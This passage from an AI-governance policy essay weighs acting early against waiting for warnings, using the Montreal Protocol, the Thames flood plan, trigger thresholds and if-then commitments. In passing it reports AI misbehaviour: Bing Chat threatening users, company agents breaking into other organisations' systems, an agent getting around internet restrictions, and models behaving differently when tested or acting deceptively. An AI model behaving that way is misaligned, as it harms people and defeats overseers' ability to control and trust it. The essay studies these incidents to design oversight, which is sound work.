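The second row reflects Collingridge's point that control becomes more expensive with time. In the last row, waiting has no advantage even if a warning is certain to come, because the ministry would usually fail to prevent the harm after being warned.

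The probability of the harm also matters. In the original example, waiting is always cheaper if that probability is below 15%, and acting now is always cheaper if it is above about 43%. Between those figures, the choice also depends on how likely a warning is, so advisers who put the probability of harm at 18% and 35% could both recommend waiting if they were sure of a warning, and both recommend acting if they expected none.

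The ministry can also pay to make a warning more likely. Suppose the chance of a warning is only 30%, so waiting costs 16.1 and acting now costs 15. If hiring testers cost 2 and raised the chance of a warning to 70%, the total expected cost would fall to 12.9, less than either option. Drafting a law in advance might make late action more reliable. If that cost another 1 and raised the success rate of late action from 80% to 90%, the total would fall to 12.5.

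### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most powerful AI models, and said that AI policy should rest on "empirical evidence and science". In an essay that year, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen colleagues argued that highly committal AI policies should meet a high standard of evidence. That standard is a sensible safeguard against rules that are costly and hard to reverse.

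*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) objects that requiring too much evidence before acting can prevent governments from ever getting that evidence. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others, and a harm without precedent leaves no record at all. For example, the space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke up on the tenth.

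Casper and colleagues also point to industries, including tobacco and fossil fuels, that used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". According to Casper and colleagues, five of the seventeen people who signed the 2024 essay had undisclosed industry affiliations. Readers should have been told about these affiliations, but the affiliations do not show that the essay's argument is wrong.

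In the most useful part of their reply, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. Process rules govern how developers work and what they must report, like a requirement to print nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to delay substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence.

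They list 15 such measures, including registering the largest models, reporting incidents, having outsiders assess risks and protecting whistleblowers. In February 2025 they judged that the European Union had adopted nine of them in full and five in part. The UK had adopted only one, a government institute to study AI.

Companies may object that these measures are a burden. Casper and colleagues answer that the leading developers have already promised to take the most demanding ones, such as risk assessments. That is a good answer for registration, which is mainly paperwork. Outside assessments could be a much heavier burden, because skilled assessors are scarce and the assessments could delay a model's release. Another worry is that the information will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that a democracy should not have to protect itself from information about what it is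 using.

By 2025 many supporters of evidence-based policy were recommending similar measures, including testing before release, more disclosure and legal protection for outside researchers. The remaining disagreement is mostly about substantive rules. Both sides would support the ministry if it introduced incident reporting now, but they may still disagree about whether a minister should have the power to withdraw a model before it has hurt anyone.

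### Whether anyone will act on a warning

In the 2017 essay that drew on the smoke experiment, Yudkowsky argued that no event would serve as a fire alarm for AGI. He thought an alarm is useful mainly because it lets people leave a building without looking foolish. He expected experts to keep disagreeing until AGI was very close or had already arrived.

Yudkowsky gave examples of inventors who misjudged their own progress. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and the two of them flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he supervised the first one. These cases show that experts can be surprised by their own work, but Yudkowsky picked them because they fit his argument, so we can't use them to estimate how often this happens.

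The events of 2026 partly support him. In February, Bengio said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" but now had evidence (Transformer, *Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). He did not expect that month's international AI summit in India to produce a treaty. OpenAI paused some training that summer after its agents attacked another AI company. Even so, the accord that six large technology companies signed with the White House in September was voluntary.

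People clearly noticed these events and did not all stay passive, but no event persuaded everyone that binding rules were necessary. This counts against the idea that nobody will react to a warning, and supports the narrower claim that no single warning will settle the argument. Nobody can test the claim about AGI itself until AGI arrives.

A warning helps the ministry only if someone acts on it. Suppose there is a 70% chance that evidence of the harm will appear in time and a 50% chance that the government will respond to it. The chance of a warning that leads to action is then 35%, below the 38% needed to make waiting worthwhile. Hiring more testers raises the chance of timely evidence but not the chance that the government will respond.

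### The Montreal Protocol

Governments have sometimes adopted binding rules before the science was settled. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most spray-can uses of CFCs in 1978, before anyone had measured any damage.

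In 1985 British scientists reported a hole that appeared in the ozone layer over Antarctica each spring. They found it with measurements that their survey had been taking since the 1950s, long before anyone suspected CFCs of damaging ozone. Scientists were still arguing about the cause in September 1987, when 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the negotiators deliberately left the hole out of their discussions because nobody could yet explain it. Research flights that month provided strong evidence that CFCs were responsible.

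The original agreement only required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. It also required a scientific review at least every four years. A two-thirds majority could tighten the limits on gases already covered, without a new treaty, and the change would bind every member. In 1990 the members agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000. Two years later they brought the deadline for richer countries forward to 1996.

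This is close to what Collingridge recommended. The first limits were modest enough to justify while the science was uncertain, and governments could correct them as they learned more. If the theory had proved wrong, industry would have lost some money on substitutes, but no country would have lost a technology it could not replace.

CFCs were an easier problem than AI, though. A few companies made most of them, and the largest, DuPont, began to support international limits in 1986, when it expected to be able to sell substitutes. The damage built up over decades, so a review every four years was frequent enough. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, it doubles twelve times in four years, growing about 4,000-fold. An AI agreement would need much more frequent reviews, and probably a way to tighten its rules between them.

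### How common false alarms are

A government that acts early will sometimes act on a danger that isn't real. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner looked for such cases in a chapter of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013), a report by the European Environment Agency. From a literature search and interviews with experts on regulation, they had 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, and they concluded that only four really were.

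The four false alarms were a corn disease in the United States, the sweetener saccharin, irradiated food and the swine flu of 1976. Most of the other cases fell into categories such as real risks, risks that scientists were still debating, and alarms that had never led to regulation. Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms was not a good argument against precaution.

Four false alarms in 88 cases does not mean that only 5% of precautions are mistaken, because the 88 were cases that people had complained about or remembered, and nobody knows how many regulations went unmentioned. The definition also makes false alarms hard to find, because a case does not count while scientists are still debating the risk, and some of those debates may never end. The count also leaves out any rule that addresses a real risk but costs far more than it saves.

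The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener and his colleagues have warned against drawing conclusions from hand-picked cases. To compare precaution in Europe and the United States, they randomly sampled 100 risks from a list of nearly 3,000. Random sampling is a better way to choose cases, but they measured how strict the rules were, not how many were mistaken.

The ministry also can't judge whether it was right to act by counting false alarms. In the worked example, the harm has only a 20% chance of being real, so four out of five decisions to act now would prove unnecessary. Acting would still be right if no warning was likely, because each decision costs 15 and avoids an average loss of 20. The ministry needs to know how expensive and how reversible the unnecessary decisions are.

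Two of the four confirmed false alarms show how much the damage from a false alarm depends on the measure chosen. After studies linked saccharin to cancer in rats, American regulators proposed a ban in 1977. Congress blocked it and required a warning label instead. Scientists later found that the rat results did not apply to people, and Congress removed the label in 2000. The false alarm did little damage because people could keep using saccharin.

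In 1976 a new strain of swine flu killed a soldier at an American army base, and the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. The vaccine caused a paralysing nerve disorder in about one in 100,000 of them. Albert Sabin, who had developed the oral polio vaccine, came to argue that the government should make the vaccine but store it until the disease spread. That would have avoided most of the harm and kept most of the protection, provided officials could vaccinate people quickly enough after a second outbreak.

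The ministry could treat its emergency powers the same way. It could draft the law, let Parliament examine it and rehearse its use, but bring it into force only if signs of danger appear. Officials would have to agree on those signs in advance, or they would still be arguing about them when the powers were needed.

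## Setting warning signs and acting on them

If the ministry keeps its emergency powers in reserve, it has to say what would trigger them. Water engineers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A flood barrier takes so long to build that they have to commit to one before they know how high the sea will rise, and a barrier in the wrong place wastes a great deal of money.

### Planning in stages

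In adaptive planning, officials do what is useful whatever happens, prepare further steps without taking them, and decide in advance which signs would call for each one. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) worked out a version of this for the Rhine delta in the Netherlands in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*. They use "signpost" for the information that planners track, such as the sea level, and "trigger" for the value at which a prepared action begins.

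Planners start by defining success, which in the Dutch example means no floods for the next hundred years and a shortage of fresh water about once a decade at most. They then estimate when each measure would stop meeting that standard, a point Haasnoot and colleagues call its sell-by date. The date differs between scenarios and can be approximate, such as 50 years from now but possibly 40 or 60. For the area around the IJsselmeer, a lake that stores fresh water for much of the country, the researchers estimated that the existing policy would be good enough for about 30 years and that improvements could add another ten.

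The planners need another measure ready when one expires, so they map the possible routes from each measure to the next. The map also shows which choices rule out others. If the Dutch install large pumps to keep the lake at its present level, they can no longer let it rise to store extra water for droughts.

A map for the ministry might start like this.

| Measure | What to do now | Sign that it is no longer enough |
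|---|---|---|
| Engineers test models with the companies' consent | Hire them | A company refuses access, or models often behave differently when they detect a test |
| Compulsory tests before release | Draft the law | Tests find a dangerous ability that the company's safeguards do not contain |
| Power to withdraw a model | Draft it and rehearse its use | Anyone can download an equally capable model |
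| Help for hospitals and power companies to repair their software | Start with the most exposed | Attacks still do serious damage |

The first sign could appear even if AI had stopped improving. An official who watched only test scores would not notice when a company stopped cooperating.

There is little direct evidence that adaptive planning leads to better results, though it sounds sensible. Haasnoot and colleagues tried their method on a simplified version of the Dutch problem. They accept an older argument that watching one plan unfold cannot prove that a planning method works, because nobody knows how a rival plan would have done in the same years.

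### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

London has used adaptive planning for longer than most. The Thames Barrier, a row of gates across the river, closes to keep tidal surges out of the city. Planning and building the barrier and the walls around it took 30 years after the floods of 1953, according to *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (Ramsbottom and Reeder, 2008). The barrier's designers gave it a useful life of 60 years, based on climate assumptions from the early 1970s. The German development agency GIZ (2024) reports an estimate of 20 to 30 years for another major change to the defences.

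Ramsbottom and Reeder, who worked on the plan, explain how to find the latest safe date for a decision. Planners choose an indicator and the value at which the defences would no longer be good enough. They use the indicator's rate of change to predict when it will reach that value, then subtract the time needed to plan and build. If the sea will reach the limit in 2070 and the work takes 25 years, they must decide by 2045. If the sea might reach the limit in 2060, they should decide by 2035.

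One indicator is how often the Barrier closes. More closures leave less time for maintenance, so in 2008 the planners assumed a limit of 70 a year. Brand and Haigh later put the limit at an average of 50. Once closures reach the limit, the operators have to leave the gates open on some high tides, which is safe only if the walls upstream are higher. Lowering the limit from 70 to 50 therefore brings forward the deadline for raising those walls.

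The government approved the Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012. The planners assumed that the sea would rise by 90 centimetres by 2100, but designed the plan so that the Environment Agency could adapt it to a rise of up to 2.7 metres (Environment Agency, *Thames Estuary 2100*, 2016). The agency monitors ten indicators, from sea level and river flows to people and property. It reviews them every five years and updates the plan every ten (Environment Agency, *Taking an adaptive approach*).

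The first full update came in 2023. Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists what changed.

| | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for raising defences upstream of the Barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Deadline for deciding how to replace or improve the Barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Time needed to plan the upgrades downstream | 5 years | 10–15 years |

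The last two changes came at least partly because the agency better understood how long its own work takes. The new or improved barrier has to be working by 2070, so the later deadline would have left 20 years for approval and construction, while the new one leaves 30. The agency had favoured two options in 2012, but found on review that the costs and benefits of all the options were closer than it had thought, and kept them all open.

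This is good evidence that officials will move a deadline when a scheduled review shows they need to, but nobody will know for decades whether they moved it far enough. The agency also has an easier job than the ministry, because the sea rises slowly and people agree on how to measure it.

### How early the trigger has to be

The Thames calculation works for AI too, but the numbers are much less forgiving. Suppose the ministry needs 18 months to respond to a warning: three to confirm it, nine to pass a law and six to put the safeguards in place. If an ability doubles every d months and the response takes L months, then during the response it grows by a factor of

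2^(L/d)

A measure that doubles every four months grows by a factor of about 23 (2^4.5) in 18 months, and one that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of about 6. The trigger therefore has to be set at about 1/23 or 1/6 of the level that worries the ministry.

Say the officials want safeguards in place before AI can complete year-long software projects, which take a person about 2,000 hours. If the time horizon doubles every four months, they have to start work on the safeguards when it reaches 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon was about 40 hours in September 2026, so they would have to start around February 2027. If the horizon doubles every seven months, they can wait until it reaches 337 hours.

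If month-long projects already worry the officials, the trigger at the faster pace is about seven hours, which models passed in early 2026. The officials should have started then, so all they can do now is respond faster.

The next table shows how much they would gain. It also includes the delay between a model crossing the trigger and anyone noticing, which can be as long as the gap between two checks.

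| Longest time from crossing the trigger to a working response | Growth if the ability doubles every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months (law already passed, constant monitoring) | 3-fold | 2-fold |
| 18 months (no law yet, constant monitoring) | 23-fold | 6-fold |
| 21 months (no law yet, a check every three months) | 38-fold | 8-fold |
| 30 months (no law yet, a check once a year) | 181-fold | 20-fold |

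If the response takes six months, the trigger for month-long projects rises from seven hours to 59, which was still ahead of Astra. Passing the law in advance and suspending it until a trigger appears helps the ministry more here than any improvement in its forecasts. The officials should also time a rehearsal, since the Thames planners had to double or triple one of their estimates.

Measurement error also matters. METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, and at a four-month doubling time, growing from the lower figure to the higher would take nearly 11 months. A cautious ministry would act when the upper end of the interval reaches the trigger.

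The calculation assumes that abilities grow steadily. Some jump, as scores on the MATH test did in 2022, and then no trigger on the same scale comes early enough. If such a jump could cause irreversible harm, the safeguards have to be in place before any warning.

### False alarms and missed signs

A lower trigger catches more real dangers but also raises more false alarms. Suppose the ministry's engineers test 100 models, ten of them dangerous, and must choose the score that triggers an alarm.

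| | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low trigger | 9 | 1 | 27 |
| High trigger | 6 | 4 | 9 |

The low trigger catches three more dangerous models but causes 18 more false alarms, so it is better if missing a dangerous model does more than six times as much harm as a false alarm. That is surely true if an alarm means two weeks of extra testing, but less obvious if it means withdrawing a model that hospitals depend on.

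The engineers can reduce this trade-off by using two stages. The low trigger starts a closer examination of the 36 models that exceed it. If that examination clears 24 of the 27 harmless models and wrongly clears one of the nine dangerous ones, the ministry withdraws 11 models, of which eight are dangerous. It would catch more dangerous models than with the high trigger alone and withdraw a third as many harmless ones. This works only if the second stage uses new evidence, because running the same test again would mostly repeat the same mistakes.

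Three-quarters of the first-stage alarms in this example are false, and the ministry should say so before the alarms begin. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, warns that false alarms erode credibility and create pressure to relax the standard, while missed signs let harm build up undetected. A minister who has already told Parliament to expect 27 false alarms will be in a better position after the tenth.

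### If-then commitments

AI companies have their own version of triggers, called if-then commitments. Karnofsky (2024) describes these as promises that if a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards must be in place, and that the developer will delay deployment if necessary. For example, a company might promise that if a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, the company will block requests for that help and protect the model's weights from theft before releasing it.

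Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) argues that the main attraction of if-then commitments is that people can agree on them without agreeing on a forecast. An adviser who expects dangerous models in 2027 and one who expects them in 2050 can both sign, because they only have to agree on what should happen if such a model appears. By mid-2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed policies of this kind, and sixteen companies had said they would write something similar.

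The same feature makes the promises easy to make. A company that thinks the condition is years away loses little by signing, so its signature is weak evidence of what it will do when the condition is met, as it was for some companies in 2026.

### What happened to the commitments in 2026

Anthropic changed its pledge first. Earlier versions of its safety policy committed it to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the version it adopted in February, Semafor and the newsletter *Transformer* reported, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. One argument for the change is that a careful company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But no company in a close race has a significant lead, so the pledge no longer applies when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

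OpenAI's policy has two thresholds for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. In August the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra was at the Critical level for cyberattacks, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it classified Astra as its first model at that level. Two days later it began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, and said only a small group of testers would have access to the model's full abilities.

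So crossing the threshold did change what OpenAI released, but the company decided whether the model had crossed it, which safeguards to use and whether they were good enough. OpenAI had first treated a model as High for cyberattacks only about seven months earlier, in February. A ministry that began responding at High and needed 18 months would have been about eleven months late.

The pauses that summer arose instead from security tests in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, as both companies disclosed. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI stopped more of its work after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards.

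The pauses were more than symbolic, because the companies gave up valuable training time. But they were responding to accidents, not to a threshold they had announced in advance. Outsiders had no agreed standard for judging whether two weeks was long enough, or what "confident" meant.

Governments mostly relied on voluntary measures. The accord that six companies signed with the White House covers internal controls and outside auditors but has no legal force. The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents, and American regulators were investigating several of the large developers. The British government's AI update that September listed no bill on the most advanced models, and a week later a parliamentary committee called for AI legislation. In July the European Union had postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI until at least December 2027. None of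 these governments had said beforehand how it would respond to such an incident.

### Whether a trigger should force a response

Sarma and colleagues advise against treating indicators as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. AI systems have passed professional exams and beaten tests meant to stay hard for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Sarma and colleagues think this is partly because thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute what a threshold means once a system crosses it, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody could foresee. They would use indicators to organise regular assessments, without committing in advance to a particular action.

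They still want concrete triggers for the assessments themselves, such as an AI system completing several-week software projects on its own, or AI automating more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise any plan that assumes powerful AI is far off.

Ignored milestones are weaker evidence against binding triggers than they seem, because no government had promised to act when a model passed a law exam. The lack of action shows that a threshold changes little when no one has committed to a response, which could equally be a reason to make that commitment.

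*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes this further. It imagines that companies had committed in 2020 to pause AI development if models appeared to behave deceptively or pretended to share their developers' aims. Models have since done these things or come close, so the essay argues that companies should pause now. The argument is a useful check on people who keep moving their thresholds. But it is easy to choose a threshold for 2020 when we already know that models have crossed it, and someone writing then might have worded it so loosely that a contrived laboratory test would count. This supports Sarma and colleagues' point that thresholds are hard to specify.

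Another weakness, according to Mengesha, is that nobody knows how anyone else would respond. He cites experiments in which groups had to contribute money to avoid a shared catastrophe. When the players did not know where the threshold for catastrophe was, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted to cooperate. He proposes a registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies file their if-then plans, including the money set aside for them. A company might also post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act on its own trigger.

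He suggests that openness may achieve a lot even without legal force, but the events of 2026 suggest that it has limits. Anthropic's change was public and journalists reported it within days, yet nothing prevented it. A bond would at least have made the change expensive. But a company with a bond at stake has a reason not to discover that its model has crossed the threshold, so someone else has to run the tests.

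The ministry could draw on both sides by making the process binding but leaving the response open to correction. When the engineers report that a model has crossed a trigger, the prepared action would take effect after 30 days unless the minister publishes her reasons for stopping it. She could still respond to unforeseen circumstances, but she could no longer prevent action by failing to decide. Thirty days is too long when the harm is irreversible, such as the publication of dangerous weights, so in those cases the action should take effect immediately and the review should follow.

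### Who watches, who decides and how often

People who would lose from the response to a warning sign should not be the ones watching for it. A company that would have to delay a release, or an official whose department would have to fund the safeguards, has a reason to find the evidence inconclusive. The forty engineers could watch for the signs, and an outside group could repeat a sample of their tests.

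Companies will have to supply some of the evidence anyway. Sarma and colleagues consider the share of AI research done by AI the most relevant early sign of a sudden acceleration, and only the companies can measure it well. They also point out that no company wants to be the first to publish this figure, since it could attract attention from rivals and regulators. The ministry could ask all the companies for it at once, in the same format, and have the engineers check a few of the answers.

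Missing evidence needs its own rule, because otherwise a company could avoid a trigger by staying silent. If six months pass without a valid test of a leading model, the ministry could treat that as a warning sign and start the closer examination.

The minister decides, and the plan should name a deputy for when she is away. Even with the Thames plan, the agency's partners asked for clearer roles and responsibilities more than ten years after the government approved it. A parliamentary committee or the national auditor could check afterwards whether the minister followed the process.

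A reasonable rule is to check the signs at least once per doubling. If the doubling time is four months, checking every three months would be enough. The Environment Agency's five-year interval would allow 15 doublings, or 33,000-fold growth. The ministry should also hold a review after any serious incident, and whenever a company releases a model that is clearly ahead of the rest.

The officials should review the triggers once a year to check whether a test has become too easy to be informative, whether the doubling time has changed, and whether the response would take as long as they assumed. Mengesha warns that monitoring without steady money and staff decays into occasional check-ins that give no early warning, so its budget should last longer than one funding round.

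### Recording the reasons

People judge decisions by their results, even when they try not to. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described a surgeon's decision to operate and told some participants that the patient lived and others that he died. Participants rated the decision as better when he lived, although the surgeon knew the same things in both versions. A minister who expects to be judged this way has a reason to choose whatever will be easiest to defend later.

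A written record made at the time is the best protection, for her and for the public. It should be short enough that officials will actually write it, and should include:

- the date, the decision and the person who made it;
- the other options and the expected cost of each;
- the probability of the harm, as a range if necessary, and the evidence for it;
- any adviser who disagreed, and why;
- what would change the decision, and the date of the next review.

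Suppose the minister decides not to act on a harm that would cost 100. She recorded a 10% chance of it happening, and acting would have cost 15. The expected loss from doing nothing was 10, so her decision was reasonable even if the harm then happens. Now suppose the record also includes estimates of 40% from two advisers who had seen new test results, but no reason for setting those estimates aside. Then the decision was bad, whether or not the harm happens.

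One case rarely settles whether the 10% was right, so a later reader can learn more from all the records together. If the ministry declined to act on 20 unrelated harms and gave each a 10% chance, about two should have happened. If the estimates were sound, five or more would happen only about 4% of the time, so a reader who finds that many should suspect the estimates.

The ministry has to record its decisions to wait as carefully as its decisions to act, or the sample will leave out most of its mistakes. Officials seldom write memos about things they did not do. The three-monthly review gives them an occasion to write one, even if it only says that they looked for warning signs and found none.
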